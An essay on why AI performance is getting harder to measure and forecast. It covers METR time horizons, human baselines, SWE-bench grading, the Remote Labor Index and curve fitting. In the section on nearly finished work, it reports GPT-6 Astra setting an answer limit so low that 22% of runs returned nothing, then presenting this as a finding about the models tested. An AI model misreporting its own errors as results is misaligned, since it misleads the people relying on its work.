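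Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The added tasks made the results more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR warned that even the larger suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

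The estimate for the next model in the series was less precise again. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for it as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR computes its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and results and refitting the curve. If a sample contains few of the model's failures on long tasks, the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task in the suite.

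The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. As Lee notes, this could have been a real acceleration or a statistical artefact, and it was impossible to tell which from the data.

The results also became more sensitive to technical choices. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026).

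The warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. By August, METR had not published horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. It has limited capacity to run evaluations, so the lack of hard tasks may not be the only reason those horizons are missing.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the suite had run out of headroom only at the "arbitrary" 50% level, and that plenty remained at 80% and even more at 95%. He is right about 80%. If success falls with task length at the rate β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours, and 197 of the 228 tasks are shorter than eight hours. Very high success rates are harder to measure because there are few failures to count. METR thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly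 diverse tasks in every band of task lengths, which is more than its whole suite.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced longer tasks, which raised the test's ceiling. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. AI evidently kept improving after the old suite could no longer measure it reliably.

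### Forecasting from a nearly full test

The most direct remedy is to use harder tasks. In item response theory, the information a task provides about a test taker's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 for a task an AI solves half the time, but only about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time, so about 25 of the easier tasks provide as much information as one of the harder ones.

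Suitable tasks may become steadily more expensive to produce. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that only a small group of experts can write questions at the limit of what the best models can do, and that the cost of replacing old questions rises faster and faster as models improve. They assume this acceleration in their mathematical model rather than prove it. METR's difficulty in timing people on long tasks offers some support for their argument.

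A new test also needs a new human baseline, and the gap has to be measured again. The best AI score was lower on OSWorld 2.0 than on OSWorld, though AI hadn't become worse, so a forecaster can't draw one line through the gaps on both tests. But if enough models have taken both, the method of Ho and colleagues can put the results on one scale.

A single measurement near the top of a test is too imprecise to predict dates well. METR's version 1.1 results since 2023 imply that the time horizon doubles every 131 days. At that rate, a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) would be 22 months away if Claude Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 hours, the low end of the interval, but only 6 months away if it were 66 hours, the high end.

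The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that would move a forecast date by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

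Forecasters should not treat saturated scores as exact when fitting trends, but they should not delete them either. If they remove every horizon above 16 hours, the trend will seem to flatten there because only the lower points remain. They should instead record each such result as "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call this a censored observation and have standard methods for fitting trends to such data.

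A lower bound on a model's ability can be enough to refute a forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The model nearly saturated the tasks, so the estimate could only be narrowed to between 8 minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Even the bottom of the range was past that level in 2026, so progress was faster than they had expected, but the test was too easy to show by how much.

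## Does matching people on a test mean matching them at the work?

A benchmark can mislead even when it has plenty of hard tasks left. Suppose AI reaches the human score on a programming test, and a newspaper reports that AI has matched humans at programming. The newspaper has treated the test as a stand-in for programming and the people who took it as a stand-in for humans in general.

How well a test can stand in for a kind of work depends on its construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is used to measure. Researchers usually check a test of people against something outside the test, such as how well high scorers later do in the job. That evidence doesn't necessarily apply to AI. A law exam helps predict whether a graduate can advise clients because people who have learned the law have usually also learned to ask questions and to notice when somebody is leaving something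 out. An AI can know the law without having those skills, so its exam score can be poor evidence that it can advise clients.

### Who counts as human

The human baseline depends on who took the test, how hard they tried and how the researchers combined their results. METR timed skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If they took half as long on every task, an AI's four-hour time horizon would become two hours.

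METR also leaves out failed attempts when it measures how long tasks take people, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The measured task lengths would go up if METR counted a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. They would also go up if it used the ordinary average of the successful times, which is about 25% higher than the geometric mean it uses now. Either change would lengthen AI's time horizon even though the AI's performance stayed the same.

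Pay and time limits also affect how well people score. Someone who earns the same whether or not they succeed may give up on a problem they would have solved at work. If a task takes most people two hours and the test allows one, the baseline mainly reflects the time limit.

The human score also depends on whether it comes from one person or a group. Suppose three experts each answer 80% of the questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them is right 89.6% of the time. An AI that scores 85% does better than each expert but worse than the majority vote, and either comparison could be reported as one with "human performance". One forecasting benchmark, for instance, takes its baseline from a group of superforecasters (people selected for their exceptionally accurate past forecasts) surveyed in 2024. Even on a fixed task, measurements of human performance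 can differ, as when different teams measured different human error rates in speech recognition.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues called for better human baselines in a 2025 workshop paper, *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether AI has outperformed experts working under good conditions or a few tired volunteers.

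### What better-motivated people would change

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much can depend on the human baseline. METR recorded how often the programmers it tested succeeded, as well as how long they took. The post uses these records to define a different time horizon, the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than those programmers.

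On METR's fitted curve, people's success rate falls to 50% for tasks of 98 minutes and to 22% for tasks of 16 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell to 50% at 137 minutes, so it was already ahead of people on METR's usual measure, the task length at which the success rate is 50%. But people's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, and they were more reliable than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours.

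Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell almost as slowly as people's did as tasks got longer, so the two curves met only at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post rightly warns against taking that number literally. It means Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead, on average, at every task length METR had tested.

However, METR has played down these human success rates because the programmers had little incentive to finish long tasks. The post therefore also tries out a hypothetical group who complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Against them, Claude's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes. The fitted curves imply roughly these success rates:

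| Task length | People METR tested | Better-motivated people (assumed) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 62% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

The right-hand column is the same in both comparisons, so whether Claude is ahead of people on tasks of every length or only on short ones depends entirely on a guess about how well people would do if they tried harder.

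The forecast date moves much less, by eight months at most. Using data from before Claude Opus 4.5, the post predicted that AI would pass METR's programmers at every task length in early September 2026. Assuming that people could complete 50% of the 16-hour tasks moves the date to late December 2026, and assuming 80% moves it to April 2027.

This stability comes mostly from the type of curve. The post fits a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date, and close to that date AI improves so fast that a stronger baseline delays parity by only a few months. An exponential curve would never reach parity at every task length. Extending only the trend in how quickly AI's success falls off as tasks get longer gives a date of around 2029. The data favoured the hyperbola, but that result was sensitive to which models the analysis included. So the date is robust to the choice of people only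 if one accepts the hyperbola. Measured against the people METR actually tested, Claude Opus 4.5 in effect reached parity months before the predicted date.

### Learning the test

The simplest problem on the AI side is contamination, which happens when a test's questions or answers get into the training data. An AI that has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and can solve 60% of the remaining questions will score 72%. If people also score 72%, the AI appears to match them, although it would get only 60% on fresh questions of the same kind. Contamination can also make scores rise from one model to the next without any gain in ability, because questions spread across the web after publication and later models are more likely to have seen them.

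Keeping a test's questions secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still optimise for the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT, the American college admissions test. According to METR, this can be expected on any test that a computer can mark, because such a test can also serve as a training exercise, and AI companies train their models extensively on such exercises. To avoid overstating how well AI does in the real world, a benchmark designer would have to write automatically marked tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own exercises, which is hard.

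Training for a test is legitimate and can produce real ability. Students who practise for a mathematics exam learn some mathematics. But the score alone can't show how much of the improvement carries over to other work. The gap will probably close first on the tasks that are easiest to mark.

### Code that passes its tests

METR checked how much it matters how patches are graded on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing bugs in real software. An AI's patch (its proposed change to the code) counts as correct if the software then passes a set of automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the programmers responsible for the software, also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the main version.

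For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI wrote each patch. It made the review easier on the AI by asking them not to reject patches for lacking new tests.

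The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections must be a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated most of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge. METR therefore divided the AIs' acceptance rates by 68%, so an AI with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, AI scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged its patches than when automatic tests did (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the bug.

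OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that automatic tests can also reject working patches, because developers often write the tests to check one particular change. In METR's study, these errors did little to offset the patches that tests wrongly accepted. When maintainers reviewed failed patches from 27 problems, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

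The study doesn't show that the AIs couldn't write acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their patches after a maintainer comments on them. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point difference may not apply to current models.

For forecasting, whether the gap between the two scores is growing matters as much as its size. If both scores rose by 20 points a year and the gap stayed at 24 points, AI would reach any given score with the maintainers about 14 months after reaching it on the automatic tests. If the maintainers' score rose more slowly, that delay would keep growing. METR estimated that the maintainers' score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release,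 the estimate fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1, which is very weak evidence of a slower rise. There is good evidence that the automatic tests overstated AI's usefulness, but it is still unclear whether the overstatement was growing.

### Nearly finished work

Many tests give credit for work that an employer would send back. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho proposed testing AI on tasks people regularly do at work, and started with his own, all of which AI failed. Hong and colleagues then extended the idea to other work at Epoch, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded AI against the requirements human employees have to meet.

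The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for employees.

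An AI can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely complete the whole task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an AI meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. In real work, mistakes tend to cluster, so the numbers would be less extreme. But the share of tasks completed can still stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, while average quality improves steadily.

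Some work at Epoch has already crossed that threshold. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the average score down, so the score could stay at 65% while the amount of automated work grows.

### The Remote Labor Index

AI's results on real paid work have risen steeply, which should not have happened if high scores came only from practising for tests. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost more than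 $10,000. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to reduce the chance that AI models train on them.

An AI gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained human evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide whether it fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass, with no partial credit for almost-finished work. According to Scale Labs, whose staff run the evaluations, the evaluators agree with each other 94.4% of the time.

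In October 2025 the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in mid-2026, so the best rate rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Progress has therefore not been confined to tests that computers can mark, although people who cited the 2.5% as proof that benchmark scores meant little for paid work were right about the size of the gap at the time. Claude Fable 5 still fell short of the professionals on most projects.

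Some of the rise came from better working conditions for the AI. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. This makes the newer scores better estimates of what AI can do, but it is harder to tell how much of the growth came from better models.

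Scores on the index also depend on who grades the work. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. The judge then passed 18.8% of the projects by Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, while people passed 8.3%. This made the rise in the automation rate since the earlier models look about three times as large as it was by human grading. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for choosing between them, but a forecaster who used its scores would have predicted parity far too early.

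In one project, for example, GPT-5.5 produced a picture of a redesigned bathroom that looked good. But the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and AI judges are still weak at using such software.

Time horizons don't predict how well AI does on these projects either. AI did no worse on the projects that had taken professionals longer, and if anything slightly better. It still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but it took only minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecast that AI will soon handle week-long software tasks is therefore little help in predicting when it will handle a two-hour job of another kind.

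An automation rate of 100% would mean that AI had done at least as well as the hired professional on every project in the collection, but the collection doesn't cover all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to people, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out back-end programming because it was hard to evaluate on their platform. A $200 project counts as much toward the automation rate as a $10,000 one, so the rate isn't a percentage of the money clients spend.

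In another respect, 100% is far more than parity. Each project compares the AI with a specialist in that kind of work, and no single person could match all of the architect, the animator and the data analyst. Even within one speciality, a second freelancer would presumably not match the first every time. Similarly, METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged. If another competent professional would match the original on, say, 70% of the projects, AI would reach parity with professionals at 70%, and a forecast that used 100% as the threshold would put parity too late.

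## Can past data tell a coming plateau from continued growth?

A forecaster who trusts a measure still has to decide which curve to draw through it. A linear trend adds the same amount in every period, as when a score rises by 5 points a year. An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor, as when METR's time horizon doubles every seven months. A logistic curve begins like an exponential, but its growth slows until it levels off at a maximum:

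L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the maximum, r is the growth rate at the start, and t0 is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half of K. Each period adds more than the one before it until the midpoint, and less after that.

### Why early data can't reveal the maximum

Well before the midpoint, e^(−r(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 from the denominator hardly changes the result:

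K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) ≈ K × e^(−r × t0) × e^(r × t)

The right-hand side is an ordinary exponential. Its growth rate in the early data gives r, and its starting value gives the product K × e^(−r × t0). Early data don't give K and t0 separately, so a low maximum reached soon produces nearly the same early data as a high maximum reached later. For example, if r is 1, the product is 0.674 for K = 100 and t0 = 5, and 0.676 for K = 1,000 and t0 = 7.3.

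| Time | Logistic, maximum 100 | Logistic, maximum 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 4.74 | 4.97 | 4.98 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| 6 | 73.1 | 214 | 272 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 668 | 2,009 |
| 12 | 99.9 | 991 | 109,663 |

At time 2 the two logistic curves are 5% apart, and they end up tenfold apart.

A logistic curve starts out close to an exponential, then falls below it by a percentage equal to the percentage of its maximum it has reached. At 5% of the maximum it is 5% below the exponential, and at half the maximum it is 50% below. METR puts the error in a model's time horizon at about a factor of two in either direction, so a single measurement can't reveal a slowdown until the curve has reached roughly half its maximum. Several measurements together could reveal it somewhat earlier.

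If growth is logistic, past data give little warning of a plateau. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days. A logistic curve that starts at that pace takes about 14 months to go from a tenth of its maximum to half, and another 14 to reach nine tenths. A forecaster whose data stop at a tenth of the maximum will see almost perfect exponential growth, even though most of the slowdown is only two or three years away. A much higher maximum wouldn't delay the slowdown for long. Each doubling of the maximum delays the midpoint by one doubling time, so a maximum ten times as high would delay it by about 14 months.

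### A logistic curve through METR's data

In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading models released since 2019. METR reported that the exponential fitted much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, and predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. METR had also considered a logistic curve, but that curve's turning point was far in the future.

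Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed only to show how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential improvement plausible. A later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but repeats the disclaimer.

Their curve does imply a plateau, and we can roughly estimate its height from models released near the turning point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its turning point in early June. A logistic curve is at half its maximum at that point, so the plateau is about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

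| Model | METR's 50% time horizon | Multiple of the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | At least 4.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 wasn't among the paper's 15 models, although its estimate was already public when the paper came out. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quoted it in early January. That estimate alone would not have refuted the curve, because its confidence interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, lies entirely above the three-hour plateau. METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime, which may have shifted the estimates somewhat, but hardly by enough to make a three-hour maximum plausible.

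The later measurements refute this curve and any other that levels off at a few hours, but they don't refute the claim that the data available to Ge and colleagues could not exclude a plateau. A logistic curve with a maximum of 200 hours would have fitted those data almost exactly as well as an exponential, since it would have been less than 2% below the exponential in November 2025. Even at 16 hours, it would have been only about 8% below. Each new record rules out lower maximums, and perhaps those up to about twice as high, because growth would already have slowed visibly if the maximum were that close. It provides very little evidence about maximums far above the record.

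### Errors in minutes and errors in proportion

Ge and colleagues reported that their logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. A typical error was therefore about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 for the exponential. Whether the logistic curve fits much better depends on how one measures error.

Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimize squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon. On the log scale, predicting 2 minutes when the answer is 1 minute counts the same as predicting 4 hours when the answer is 2 hours. On the scale Ge and colleagues used, those errors are 1 and 120 minutes, so the second counts 14,400 times as much when squared.

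When errors are measured in minutes, the latest models therefore determine almost all of a curve's score. With 15 models, an error of 71 minutes on just one of them would account for the exponential's entire mean squared error of 340. Errors on the early models have little effect. For example, suppose a logistic curve has a maximum of 200 minutes and its midpoint on 6 June 2025, and passes through the 40 minutes that Lee gives for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That curve gives a horizon of about 25 seconds for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but the actual figure was about 4 minutes. The curve's figure is too low by a factor of about ten, yet the error adds less than 1 to the mean squared error because it is under four minutes.

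Log errors suit these data better because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. But a log fit gives GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds as much weight as GPT-5's, even though GPT-2's is weak evidence about whether growth is slowing now.

In at least one case, the fitting method also affected the scores more than the shape of the curve did. Ge and colleagues tried a curve with two exponential components, which had an error of 2,875. That curve can reproduce METR's single exponential by giving its second component no weight, so with the same fitting method its error could not have exceeded 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted the curves in different ways and theirs have more adjustable parameters. They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. The AI models released later provide a better test, and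 the exponential was much closer on those.

### METR's objection to logistic curves

METR says on its website that it doesn't fit a logistic curve to time horizons because the logistic is a poor fit, as there is no evidence that growth is slowing. It adds that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can yield "wildly different asymptotes" (upper limits).

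The point about instability is right, and Ge and colleagues' curve is a good example. Only three of their 15 models came out after the turning point. Claude Opus 4.5 was released at almost the same time as the last of the three, but its horizon was well above the plateau. If they had included it, the curve's maximum would have had to be higher.

However, "poor fit" seems too strong, because a logistic curve with a very high maximum is practically an exponential and can fit the same data just as closely. Steady exponential growth makes the logistic's extra parameter unnecessary, but it isn't evidence against a distant plateau. If the data can't determine the maximum, they can't show that it is high, either. METR's objection is a good reason to distrust a particular plateau read off a fitted curve, but not a reason to expect the exponential to continue.

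### Stacked S-curves

Progress can also come from several technologies in succession, each with its own S-curve. Scott Alexander gives the example of airspeed records in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limits, then jets took over, and the record kept rising through three or four generations of technology. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to develop a successor. A logistic curve fitted to propeller aircraft could have predicted their limit correctly while badly underestimating how fast people would eventually fly.

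Ge and colleagues propose a similar history for AI. In their account, growth first came from training larger base models on more data, until this became too expensive. Since late 2024, growth has come mainly from reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. They multiply the contributions of these technologies instead of adding them, because reasoning is of little use without a good base model.

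They also prove a theorem about the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, every curve grows exponentially, and the product's growth rate is the sum of theirs. Growth slows by one step each time a curve passes its midpoint, because that curve soon stops contributing. After the last midpoint, the product stays at or above a quarter of its maximum. With three curves that each have a growth rate of 1 a year and midpoints four years apart, the product at first grows about 20-fold a year, then sevenfold, then threefold, and then levels off.

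The theorem shows how a series of plateaus can look like one long stretch of rapid growth. But the final plateau follows from assuming a fixed number of components. If new components keep arriving before earlier ones level off, growth can continue. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. In their view, METR's trend amounts to a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming, and we can judge whether another one on the scale of reasoning is likely only by knowing the field.

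The theorem also doesn't match the data. The growth rate of a logistic curve, or of any product of logistic curves, falls from the beginning, so doubling times can only get longer, but AI's have got shorter. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, doubling every 6.3 months, and then to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling every 3.4 months. Even if Claude Opus 4.6's horizon were only 5 hours, the low end of its interval, the later doubling time would be 4.8 months.

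Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. That doesn't explain this speed-up, because most of the slower period fell within that range, which would have made the early growth look faster than it was.

The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up, because it differs from the one in the theorem. It multiplies the base model's ability by 1 plus a term for reasoning:

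horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Without reasoning, the bracket is 1, so a model keeps its base ability. The theorem leaves out the 1, so its product would be zero in that case. As reasoning improves from almost nothing, the bracket grows slowly at first and then quickly, which can shorten the doubling time for a while.

In the fitted version, the turning points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. This is much more cautious than the simple logistic curve's projection, and results from early 2026 didn't contradict its timing.

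They did contradict its level, and the level of METR's original trend too. A horizon that started at GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and doubled every seven months would be less than six hours by May 2026, when METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The predicted plateau was probably too low as well. If reasoning was at half its maximum in June 2026 and base models had nearly stopped improving, the horizon could at most roughly double from there, to around 12 hours. By November, according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

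### Which exponential?

METR based its original doubling time of seven months on models released since 2019, but a trend fitted only to recent models is about twice as steep. *METR Time Horizons* notes that after two years, the faster pace would make time horizons about ten times as long as the slower pace would. It also says the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The speed-up therefore isn't confined to METR's tasks, although both measures may lean towards the skills AI companies train most.

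The faster trend has predicted better so far. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. Eleven months later, a seven-month doubling time would put the horizon at about 15 hours, and a 131-day doubling time would put it at about 30, which is closer to a working week of about 40. However, these figures come from different sets of tasks, and METR (2026) describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to which tasks the suite contains.

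The same model could also suggest either accelerating or steady growth, depending on the success rate used to measure its time horizon. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, a reader observed that Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had caused great excitement, was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80% success. Another commenter passed on a friend's view that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates, and someone replied that some METR staff thought so too.

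Another post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at how AI performs on research tasks inside AI companies. It estimates that the length of task AI can complete with 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's measure and Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months are too few to establish a trend, so announcing a plateau from this data would be as premature as announcing the three-hour plateau was. But the growth rate evidently depends on the kind of work, so even a perfect forecast of METR's measure could be wrong about AI's progress on company research.

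### Four curves that fit equally well

The most systematic comparison of curves is *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong. It uses item response theory on the results from METR's enlarged suite, including GPT-5.2. Unlike METR's own method, it gives each task a difficulty of its own, so two tasks that take people equally long needn't be equally hard for AI. It then tries four ways for AI's ability to change over time:

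- A straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon, because each unit of ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
- A quadratic curve, which makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially.
- A power law, which allows growth to be either faster or slower than exponential.
- An S-curve that levels off at a maximum ability.

This S-curve limits ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the one Ge and colleagues drew limits the horizon in minutes. Ability can rise in a straight line for a long time before the curve bends, and during that time the horizon grows exponentially.

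The post scored the curves by how well each would predict results left out of the fit. The scores were so close that the data gave no good reason to prefer one of the four. The predicted dates, however, were far apart:

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon: average date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: average date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
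| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates predicted by the three curves that keep rising span ten months for a one-month horizon and 31 months for a 125-year horizon, so the choice of curve matters more the further ahead one looks. Each interval also assumes that its curve is the right one. A forecaster who gives the S-curve a 20% chance can't state a 95% interval for the date, because there is about a 20% chance that AI never reaches that horizon. The intervals are also too narrow because, as the post acknowledges, it treats the human times as exact.

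The data showed no sign that growth had begun to slow. When the post fitted a power law that allowed either faster or slower growth, the fit favoured faster growth. The S-curve fitted just as well only because its bend could come after the last model in the data. The post also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date stayed close to the one set by the post's starting assumptions, so the results gave practically no information about whether such a date exists or when it would be.

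Adding older data did not settle which curve fits best. A METR researcher commented that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the post's author added the older models and refitted the curves, the curves' scores moved even closer together. The trend bends visibly around mid-2024, and none of the smooth curves follows that bend well.

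The commenters disagreed more about the level of the horizon than about its growth. By the post's estimate, METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long for a randomly chosen task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, which gave horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI systems. The statistician suspected that the post's model counted errors in METR's estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

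For distant dates, the choice of curve matters more than even a tenfold error in the level. The post estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for the straight line, and at that rate a tenfold error would shift the forecast by about 14 months. If the curve has the wrong shape, the error keeps growing as the forecast extends further ahead.

### A default when the data can't decide

Alexander suggests a rule for forecasters who know nothing about the process behind a trend. It is called Lindy's Law, and in his version a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we are unlikely to be looking at a trend just before its end. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it will last at least another s years is

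T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so T is 7. The chance of at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance of at least seven more is 50%.

He uses the rule against people who are sure that a plateau is near, and it does put the burden of proof on them. He also lists cases in which forecasters predicted a plateau too early. Official projections of solar power repeatedly showed yearly installations leveling off, and UN projections showed falling birth rates doing the same, but the trends continued. He picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

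The rule's estimate depends on when the trend began. If the relevant trend is the faster growth since early 2024, T is only a little over 2, and the chance of at least two more years falls to slightly more than half. The rule also can't predict whether the trend will end in a plateau or a speed-up.

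## How is a date of parity calculated, and how did one such forecast turn out?

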